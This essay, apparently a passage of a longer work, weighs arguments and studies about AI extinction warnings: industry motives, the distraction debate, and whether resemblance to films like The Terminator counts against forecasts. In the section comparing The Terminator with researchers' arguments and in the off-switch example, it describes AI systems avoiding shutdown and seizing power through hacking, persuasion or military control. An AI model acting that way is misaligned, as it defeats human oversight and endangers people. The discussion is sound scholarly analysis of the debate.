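AI companies also differ in what they say about extreme risks. A 2023 article that OODA Loop excerpts quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, on why the fear had spread: "Ghost stories are contagious." The same article notes that while influential people at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were warning of extreme risks, Meta was taking the opposite position. Meta was giving its models away at the time, and strict rules on dangerous AI would have made that harder. It therefore had a commercial reason to play down the risks, just as OpenAI may have had one to emphasize them, which is a reason to discount both companies' claims.

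The industry's lobbying is a more direct test of this view. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft. The bill would have required safety testing and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, it would have burdened the largest companies and spared their small rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

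OpenAI's opposition counts against the theory that it warned of extinction to get regulation. It better fits Grba's theory that companies want the prestige of sounding responsible with as little oversight as possible. But if critics switch between the two theories, calling support for rules a plot against small rivals and opposition hypocrisy, nothing a company does could count in its favour. A fairer test would be whether the particular rules a company supports would burden it more than its competitors.

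### What a motive does to a warning

A person's statement is weak evidence if they have a reason to make it whether or not it is true. A likelihood ratio measures its strength by comparing how likely they are to make the statement if it is true with how likely they are to make it if it is false.

Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and a retired scientist with nothing to sell is three times as likely to warn of the danger if it is real as if it is not. The scientist's warning should then raise the reader's estimate to about 14%. If an executive who profits from alarm is only 1.2 times as likely to give the warning when the danger is real, hearing it from the executive instead should raise the estimate to about 6%. If the executive would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 5%.

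However, it does not fall below 5%, because a selfish motive can make a warning worthless as evidence but cannot turn the warning into evidence that AI is safe.

The conflict of interest matters less for arguments, because people can check the reasoning for themselves. The theorems about power-seeking would be just as valid if an AI company had paid for them. Ball's complaint about Coxon's CNN interview helps Coxon here, because if his answer needed no inside knowledge, viewers could judge it without trusting him. The conflict is a bigger problem for Sanders, who appealed to trust when he told *Newsnight* that someone would have to be a "moron" not to listen to the experts themselves on this. It also matters for claims that only insiders can check.

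People who distrust the AI companies can still disagree about what to do about them. On 14 September, the day Lennard's article appeared, another left-wing American magazine published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026). Futrelle distrusts the industry, as Lennard does, and advises readers to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively".

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

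Lennard's main objection is that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid addressing the harms AI already does, whatever the executives believe. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, has called such claims a possible smokescreen, "whether intentionally or not", as Ball paraphrases him. Ball lists fraud, child abuse images, copyright violation and deepfakes in politics among the neglected harms.

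The best-known statement of this view is a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply from 2024, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. This is a reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether that discussion draws attention away from AI's present risks.

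Swoboda and colleagues tested that claim by breaking it into parts. On their reading, critics think talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to make laws for systems that do not yet exist. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

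Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of the four claims. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, and they usually played risks down. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called the company's biased AI images "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, so the company was still responding to present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

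Their evidence is mostly a handful of cases from 2023 and 2024, and one author works for the Future of Life Institute and so has an interest in the result. A critic could pick other cases. For example, Bareis and colleagues point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning of extinction to the European Parliament in 2023.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruited between February and June 2024. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, either about AI destroying humanity, about its present harms, or about its benefits, while a control group saw none.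 Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes or, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The table gives the average difference that the extinction headlines made, compared with no headlines.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
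| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Three or four of that many tests would pass the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only the two results in the first row and the +0.18 in the second were statistically significant. The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, and in Study 1 they also made people more worried about present harms.

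Only the −0.42 result suggests a distraction effect. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Across the groups, people rated AI as both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them.

These experiments are good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't stop readers from worrying about deepfakes. But they measured opinions after a few headlines, and the critics are mainly concerned with institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, regulators' attention and the subjects governments choose to take up. Because parliamentary time is limited, extinction risk could still displace other subjects there, even if voters can worry about both.

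The extinction story might also help the industry by failing to move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises more when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They wrote that warnings of extinction had "not produced sustained mobilization". The reaction in Congress to Coxon's posts ten months later seems to count against their argument, though the bill to ban superintelligence has stalled.

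## Whether resemblance to fiction counts against a forecast

People who dismiss the warning about AI as science fiction may be making either or both of two independent claims. One is that a forecast that resembles a film is probably false. The other is that people believe the forecast because of films, which would make their belief poor evidence for it.

### How far resemblance should lower the odds

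Resemblance to fiction counts against a forecast only if false forecasts resemble fiction more often than true ones do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of true forecasts of radical technology resembled earlier fiction, and 95% of false ones did. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. Someone who gave AI takeover a 10% probability before considering the resemblance would multiply their odds of 1 to 9 by 0.95, which lowers the probability to about 9.5%.

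The effect is small because novelists have imagined so much. Moon landings and video calls appeared in fiction before they were real, but fiction also contains time machines and invisible men. *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk Is That It Sounds Like Science Fiction*, a blogger's reply to a left-wing writer, points out that a chatbot would have sounded like science fiction a generation ago. The lack of a fictional forerunner would matter more. In the invented figures, 5% of false forecasts and 10% of true ones lack a forerunner, so the probability that such a forecast is true would rise from 10% to about 18%.

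Resemblance to fiction would count for much more if true forecasts rarely shared it. If 30% of true forecasts and 90% of false ones had some feature, finding that feature in a forecast would lower its probability from 10% to 3.6%. The features most likely to have this effect are those that storytellers add to please an audience, such as a villain with a grudge or a last-minute rescue. They are a reason to doubt a forecast that robots will conquer the world and then lose to a small band of rebels, but not the basic idea that machines might outdo people and take control.

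The ratio could exceed 1, and resemblance would then favour the forecast. Writers who follow science closely may notice real possibilities early. Stories may also help bring about what they describe, which is why Dario Amodei worries about the stories of rebellious machines in his models' training data.

### Whether the argument needs the stories

Films are surely the reason some people believe AI is an existential risk. Someone who fears AI only because of *The Terminator* would fear it whether or not it was dangerous, so their fear is no evidence either way.

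A fair test is whether someone who had never seen a film or read a novel could follow the argument and check it, and much of it passes. The agent with the off switch disables it because 0.98 is more than 0.90, and Turner and colleagues prove their theorems about power by counting options.

Fiction could have more influence where people have to rely on judgement. Carlsmith had no formula for his 40% chance that a damaging failure would grow until it disempowered nearly everyone. Anyone making such an estimate has to imagine how that might happen, and most people have films in mind when they do. Fiction may therefore have affected the estimates, even though the argument doesn't depend on it. It may have lowered some of them, since the same films make the idea seem ridiculous to other people.

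Geoffrey Hinton's history doesn't fit the idea that films planted the fear, since he saw *The Terminator* decades before he began to worry.

The pseudonymous blogger skluug offers another explanation for the overlap, that novelists and researchers both noticed that people might one day build machines more powerful than themselves, which might not share their goals. If so, the stories and the warning have a common cause. But the plot's popularity is weak evidence that it could happen, because a film needs only a premise that audiences will accept while watching, even one like time travel.

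### Treating stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky described two opposite mistakes in essays from 2007. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* covers the first. He complains that more than half the time, people respond to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They use the films like historical cases even though they don't believe them, as though AI had already led to nuclear war on some other planet. This is an example of the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

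Films make bad examples because writers choose events for their entertainment value. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct, without warning, "wouldn't be much fun to watch", even though this may be much more probable than a heroic victory over robots. A writer also has to commit to one version of events instead of assigning probabilities to several. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story written as an honest forecast, in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

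He adds that most of the work in answering a hard question is finding the possibilities worth considering. To single out one of 1,024 equally likely futures, a person needs enough evidence to halve the number of possibilities ten times. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has singled out one future without any of that evidence.

Sceptics can turn this point against Yudkowsky. If people discuss AI takeover only because films brought it to mind, they have skipped the same steps. People who warn of it therefore need reasons that would have led them to the idea anyway. A person could reach I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, for example, without any story.

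Yudkowsky also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting brains to computers would not add much intelligence, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

### Dismissing what sounds absurd

The opposite mistake comes from the absurdity heuristic, dismissing a claim because it sounds strange without weighing the evidence for it. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky grants that this often works, since most objects do not fall upwards. But anyone who understands why objects fall can calculate that a helium balloon will rise, and that calculation should outweigh how strange the claim sounds.

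Yudkowsky thinks the heuristic also fails for forecasts decades ahead, because everyday patterns change over that time. In 1913 American prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for his "absurd" statement that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic. Engineers managed it two years later. Deeper rules are more dependable. He notes that none of the twentieth century's surprises broke conservation of energy, though a reader replied that physicists had to start counting mass as energy to keep the law true.

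Scott Alexander partly defends the heuristic in Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had mocked a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland, mainly because it was absurd. He could have calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, but that would assume the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. Any proof of that would rest on another assumption, and every argument stops at a point where the person making it finds the alternative too silly to check.

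Alexander defends stopping at "that's absurd" when everyone in the conversation agrees, but not when a writer claims to settle a disputed question. He also suggests asking why a claim has come up at all. A random guess at a number between one and a million deserves no thought, because nobody had a reason to make it. People who know the technology gave reasons when they raised the possibility of AI takeover, so a critic needs to answer those reasons.

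### *The Terminator* and the expert argument

The comparison that annoys researchers most is also fairly easy to check.

| | *The Terminator* and its first sequel | The researchers' argument |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Skynet fights back when its operators try to switch it off | An agent has reason to avoid shutdown, whatever its goal |
| Awareness | Skynet becomes "self aware" | Consciousness is not required |
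| Source of power | The military puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence | People might hand over power, or the AI might get it by hacking, trade and persuasion |
| Speed | Skynet goes from activation to war in 25 days | Estimates range from a sudden leap to many years |
| Bodies | Robots hunt the survivors | The AI needs no robot body |
| Struggle | People fight a long war and can win | A far more capable AI might leave them no chance to fight |

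Researchers often deny that AI risk resembles science fiction in the machine's motive, which is where the resemblance is closest. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complains that critics attack the plots of films when the serious argument concerns machines that are indifferent to people, and gives Skynet as an example of a "malevolent" machine. In a 2021 podcast, the journalist Kelsey Piper likewise mocked the idea of robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity". But skluug checked the scripts of the Terminator films and found no loathing. In the first film Skynet "saw all people as a threat", and in the second it responds when people "try to pull the plug". Both motives fit instrumental convergence rather well.

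A bigger difference is that people in the film have a fair chance of beating Skynet, while their odds are worse in the researchers' scenario. Skynet never does anything especially clever, and skluug suspects this is because there would be no film if people had no hope of winning.

Skluug therefore considers denying the likeness misleading as well as bad tactics. A listener who hears that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then hears that machines might kill everyone, will wonder what the speaker is hiding. A Vox article, for example, said that an AI disaster would not look like the film, and described Paul Christiano's scenario of AI systems seeking influence as if he meant persuasion. Christiano replied that he included control of the military as "a central example", and that this part of his account "really is more like Terminator".

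Simply saying that AI risk is like *The Terminator* also misleads people, because it suggests time travel and gun-carrying robots. A speaker can avoid both problems by saying which parts of the film resemble the risk.

### Atomic weapons

In *Making History Available*, Yudkowsky warns against treating real events as if they were only stories. Several real warnings sounded like fiction when they were made, and their outcomes help test whether we can infer that a warning is false because it sounds like a novel.

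The chemist Frederick Soddy was arguing by 1909 that atoms could release enormous amounts of energy, according to UnHerd. H. G. Wells used Soddy's work in *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in 1956. Wells names Soddy and Ernest Rutherford among the scientists already considering how to release this energy, in a passage quoted by The Technium. In the novel, a fictional genius solves the problem in 1933.

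On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, told a meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from it were "the merest moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London. Szilard (1968) writes in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing a street when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, each split atom could split two more. One neutron would become two, then four, then more than a trillion trillion after 80 rounds.

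Szilard had read Wells's novel the year before but "didn't regard it as anything but fiction". The novel showed him what a bomb could do, but he needed physics to believe that one was possible. Because he had read the novel, he assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1934 he sent a copy of the book to the chairman of the General Electric Company in Britain. In the accompanying letter, he joked that it was all "moonshine", then added that writers might prove better than scientists at forecasting the industrial uses of the new physics.

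Rutherford's doubts were reasonable at the time. The known ways of splitting atoms used far more energy than they released, and beryllium, Szilard's first candidate for a chain reaction, proved unable to sustain one. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. A few weeks later he learned that German chemists had split uranium.

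Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". On 3 March 1939, after one afternoon's work, Leo Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons that a chain reaction would require.

UnHerd argues that an ordinary reader in 1933, faced with two eminent scientists who disagreed, should have been uncertain and a little scared, and that the same goes for AI now. This is sensible advice, but everybody already knows how the 1933 example turned out. Wells correctly predicted atomic weapons, but so far no atomic war has destroyed the world's cities, and the world government that follows it in his novel has not appeared. The case is a good reason to take a strange technology seriously, but a weaker reason to expect the disaster that fiction attaches to it.

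### Asteroids and the giggle factor

Astronomers found the first asteroid known to cross the Earth's orbit in 1932, and by 1941 the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson was writing about what would happen if such an object hit. Chapman (1998) recounts in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* that this and similar warnings had little effect. In the 1970s the idea appeared in novels and in what Chapman calls a "grade C" film, *Meteor* (1979).

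Evidence led scientists to take asteroid impacts seriously. They used rocks from the Apollo missions to date the Moon's craters and work out how often large objects strike. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that a six-mile-wide asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs. Chapman puts the chance of an impact by an object more than a kilometre wide at about one in a thousand per century.

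People kept laughing at the idea of defending the Earth against asteroids. In *Planetary Defense*, France (2000), a US Air Force officer, calls this the "giggle factor" and writes that even supporters joked about the idea, though an American's chance of dying in an impact was then estimated at 1 in 20,000, about the same as in an air accident. In 1990, a year after an uncatalogued asteroid passed close to the Earth, Congress told NASA to study the problem. The resulting plan was named Spaceguard after a project in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, and NASA gave it less than a million dollars.

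In July 1994 the world watched pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. NASA set up its programme to search for near-Earth objects after the collision (Landis, Johnson and Fast, *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*). Even so, American astronomers were still complaining about the "giggle factor" in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*. NASA formally took responsibility for planetary defence only in 2016 (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*). The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* used the line "Earth strikes back" to preview a 2022 test in which NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to change its orbit.

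The danger from asteroids was real all along, although the alarms were sometimes mistaken. In March 1998 astronomers said that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, then withdrew the warning a day later. The search for alien intelligence has met similar ridicule, which no discovery has yet ended. In *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, Wright and Oman-Reagan (2017) blame campy science fiction for this "giggle factor".

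Asteroid researchers could estimate the risk of an impact by counting the craters left by past ones, but AI researchers have no such record to work from because no AI takeover has ever happened.

### Self-replicating machines

The fear of runaway nanotechnology has not come true. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. A machine that copied itself every 1,000 seconds would have more than 68 billion descendants within ten hours. Drexler warned that escaped replicators might consume the living world, an outcome known as "grey goo".

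In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to a wide audience with an essay in *Wired* that urged scientists to give up some lines of research in nanotechnology, genetics and robotics. In 2002, Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about a swarm of tiny machines that escapes from a laboratory.

The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in 2001 that Drexler's machines could not work. He said a machine that placed atoms one by one would need many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build things. They debated in print in 2003 but did not agree.

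In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no interest from industry or mainstream science in building them. They were more concerned that tiny particles might be toxic. Drexler himself wrote that year that useful manufacturing would not require machines that could replicate on their own in the wild. The fear of self-replicating nanomachines faded, though nobody had proved them impossible.

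Someone who dismissed grey goo in 2002 because it sounded like *Prey* would have been right so far, but the same reasoning would have led them to dismiss the atomic bomb in 1933 and asteroid impacts in 1979. Smalley's chemical objections were a better reason to doubt grey goo because they concerned the machines themselves, and so was the fact that nobody was trying to build such machines. AI sceptics can't use the second reason, since companies are spending heavily to build more capable agents.

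### Why remembered cases cannot give a base rate

These three cases don't show how often warnings that sound like fiction come true, because the answer depends on what "come true" means. The atomic bomb exists, asteroid impacts are a real hazard, and the replicators never appeared, so the share could be a third or two-thirds. If only a global catastrophe counts, the share is zero. But for warnings of extinction it would always be zero, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

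Three cases are also too few to establish a base rate. Even if they had been drawn at random and exactly one had come true, the standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 1% to 91%. They were not drawn at random, because writers retell the story of Rutherford and Szilard for the eminent scientist's mistake and the speed of the answer, while most failed warnings are forgotten. To get a real base rate, a researcher would have to choose a period, collect every warning published in it, and set the criteria for success before looking at the outcomes.

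How far to trust the absurdity heuristic also depends on the missing figure. Yudkowsky claims that over the past few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to call forecasts absurd. A reader of the essay objected that the strange things that did happen are "a highly self-selected sample".

Suppose one person calls ten forecasts absurd, meaning that each has a 1% chance, while another says "I don't know" and gives each 50%. If one of the ten comes true, the first person gave the actual set of outcomes about nine times as much probability as the second did. If two come true, the second gave it more than ten times as much as the first. In both cases, someone who gave every forecast 10% would have assigned the actual outcomes a higher probability than either of them.

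## How fiction affects whether people believe the warning

Resemblance to a film may affect whether people believe warnings of an AI takeover, even though it is weak evidence about whether one will happen. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that when the institute first tried to talk about AI risk, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator ...". A picture like that might have frightened readers or led them to take the article less seriously.

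### How a film could raise or lower belief

In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people use ease of recall to judge how common or likely something is, which they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. When the researchers asked which sex had more names on the list, 80 of the 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names, because those names were easier to remember.

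The availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, often works because people encounter common things more often and so remember them better. It misleads them when something else makes an example memorable, such as fame or elaborate special effects.

Nobody can remember an AI takeover, so people have to judge how likely one is by how easily they can imagine it. Tversky and Kahneman thought that ease of imagining, like ease of remembering, could mislead people. A vivid account of everything that might go wrong on an expedition can make it seem extremely dangerous, although the account does not make any of it more likely. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* can easily picture a war with machines, and may therefore think it more probable.

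The same film could instead make people less likely to believe the warning, even if they find the danger easy to picture. They watch it for fun, as they watch films about vampires and giant sharks, so a warning that reminds them of it may sound like entertainment too.

These effects could also cancel out. If a picture of the Terminator made 10 readers in 100 more worried and another 10 less worried, a survey that compared averages would find no difference.

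### "Killer robots"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested that accusation in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans.

Half of the respondents read questions about "lethal robots" and "killer robots", and the other half read drier terms such as "autonomous weapons". The wording made almost no difference, Carpenter reported on the blog Duck of Minerva. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40% opposed them strongly. But with 500 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a difference of less than about six percentage points.

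A reader of the blog suggested that the label might hurt the campaign by reminding people of *The Terminator* and making a serious issue easy to belittle. Carpenter had also wanted to test that idea, and found that the label had little effect in either direction.

Young and Carpenter also asked half of the respondents which science fiction films and series they had seen, and then for their views on the weapons. The other half answered in the reverse order. In Good Authority, they report that reminding people of science fiction first had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of it were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had just answered the questions about films. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of the research, adds that viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator*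 were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of *Star Trek*.

The researchers controlled the wording and order of the questions, but not how many films people had seen. People who already distrusted military machines may have chosen to watch more films about them. The stronger reaction among fans who had just thought about films is better evidence that fiction affected their opinions, though it comes from a small part of the sample.

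Opposing a weapon is also different from believing a forecast. Someone may want to ban killer robots because they believe a machine should not decide who dies, without expecting any machine to rebel. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction.

*Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) draws on Carpenter's interviews with leading campaigners and observations of the campaign's main events. Carpenter had earlier written on the blog that, judging by conversations with campaigners, the label was mostly a way to interest the media and seemed to have worked. Some campaigners also welcomed the films. In 2014 Mary Wareham wrote a post for the campaign's website titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". So a science fiction label may bring a warning to more people's attention even if it does not change what they think of it.

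### Whether fans are more afraid

Surveys comparing science fiction fans with other people give conflicting results. In 2015 Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed 1,541 Americans. According to Pintér, those who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences.

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, found that people who had seen more robot films had less negative attitudes to robots. They asked 287 people which of 12 films they had seen and measured their attitudes with a standard questionnaire. The correlation was −0.28, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one, so viewing could account for only about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

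Three films with sympathetic robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, each had a small independent link with warmer attitudes. *The Terminator* had no significant link. However, 132 of the participants were visitors to a London film event built around *Blade Runner*, where Riek was exhibiting a robot. Riek and colleagues point out that people who enjoy science fiction are probably more interested in technology to begin with.

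A larger American survey also found more support for AI among science fiction fans. In March 2020, 67% of people who often watched science fiction wanted more work on developing AI, compared with 55% of those who never watched it, according to the University of Delaware. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used later answers from the same panel to see whose views had changed. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict a change. Fans who followed technology news supported AI more, while fans who often discussed technology supported it less.

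| People surveyed | Attitudes of those who watched more science fiction |
|---|---|
| 287 people in London and online, 2010 | Less negative about robots |
| 1,000 Americans, 2013 | More opposed to autonomous weapons |
| 1,541 Americans, 2015 | More afraid of robots and AI |
| 1,900 Americans, 2020 | More in favour of developing AI |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different things. A science fiction fan can be excited about AI, want more of it, and still fear it more than someone who never thinks about it. People are also less alarmed by a household robot than by an armed one.

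But none of the surveys can show how the films affected viewers. If people who like technology watch more science fiction, fans will seem favourable to AI even if every film makes them slightly more nervous. The 2020 panel is better evidence than a single survey because it compares the same people over time, but they still chose what to watch.

### Experiments with films and pictures

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues measured the effect of a film by randomly assigning 56 students to watch one of two. One group saw *Robot & Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his helpful robot. The other saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview a man building a time machine.

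Afterwards, the students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a robot could do for elderly people, scoring a point higher on a five-point scale. But they were hardly more willing to use such a robot. The difference was 0.16 points, which could easily be due to chance. Both results were almost the same two weeks later.

The film made a technology easier to picture but did not clearly make people want it. The study included so few students that the true effect on willingness could have ranged from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds. A film about a friendly robot is also a poor guide to the effects of *The Terminator*. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about dangerous technology might have produced more negative results.

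In an experiment by James Bingaman and colleagues, which Brewer and colleagues describe, people read about AI either as a source of social progress or as a danger that could get out of control. Some also saw images of menacing machines from films, including Skynet, while others saw benign helper robots. Support for AI was lowest among people who received the alarming text with the menacing images, and highest among those who received the hopeful text with the benign ones.

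This suggests that a picture of Skynet beside a warning may strengthen the warning rather than make readers dismiss it as silly. The "killer robots" result was different, perhaps because a picture is more vivid than a change of name. But Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI, and a reader might come to oppose AI without believing that it will take over.

In a study reported by Pintér, 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about people and robots. Nearly half then considered a technological takeover realistic. The researchers did not establish what the students thought beforehand, so the films may have made no difference.

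Fiction can also change what people think is justified. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The stories did not reduce their trust in politics, although many would have expected them to.

### How people use the stories

Interviews show more clearly how films influence people who don't take them literally. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half before the release of ChatGPT and half in 2024 and 2025. Fifty mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight students said it had not influenced them, though seven of them had brought it up themselves. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

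The students found it much easier to describe a terrible future than a good one. Many of their good futures were little more than smart homes and robots that did the washing-up. Yet most did not think the terrible futures likely, although the simplest account of the availability heuristic predicts that they would. One student first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection she did not expect things to turn out that way.

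Most students thought science fiction exaggerated real problems. Only six called it entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. They typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. People who think this way could accept the idea of AI takeover and still reject a warning about the next decade. However, the interviewers had asked about life 50 to 100 years ahead, which may have encouraged the students to think of distant dates.

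Experience of real AI had mixed effects. Students in the later interviews relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and jobs. Some thought ChatGPT showed how exaggerated the films were, while others thought its fluency made the films more plausible.

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots. This is plausible, and a few students reacted against the films' gloom by becoming more positive about AI. But the researchers did not give anyone a warning to assess, so the suggestion is untested.

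The label "science fiction" may do more damage when experts use it. In a British study of 20 discussion groups, Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger found that people often mentioned science fiction jokingly or critically, as a quick way to express a view they already held. Kitzinger later argued that scientists use fiction as an "alibi", blaming films for the public's fears to avoid answering those fears. She studied other technologies, such as stem cells and genetically modified crops, but David Krueger described AI researchers doing much the same when outsiders raised the danger of extinction.

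### What researchers have not measured

Pintér, who also worked on the Budapest interviews, reviewed the research on science fiction and AI and found few experiments and no studies of long-term effects. The researchers mostly measured fear, liking or support, and none of them tested whether people trust a speaker less when a warning sounds like science fiction. Someone might come out of *The Terminator* more afraid of AI and still distrust a scientist who warns about extinction.

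Researchers could fairly easily test how fiction affects belief in the warning by giving the same warning to three randomly assigned groups. One group would also see a picture of the Terminator, another would get a sceptic's remark that the warning is "science fiction", and the third would get the warning alone. The researchers would then ask everyone how likely the danger seemed and how far they trusted the speaker. If about half of people normally believed the warning, the researchers would need roughly 1,600 people per group to reliably detect a change of five percentage points. Asking the same questions beforehand would also show whether some people became more worried while others became less so.

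### What an hour of argument did

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

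In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience the same questions before and after the event. People chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people they matched across both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

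That exaggerates the change, because the median rose by only one range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more from the objections, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better, though ten people are too few to tell.

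Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Those who stayed may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though their answers were anonymous.

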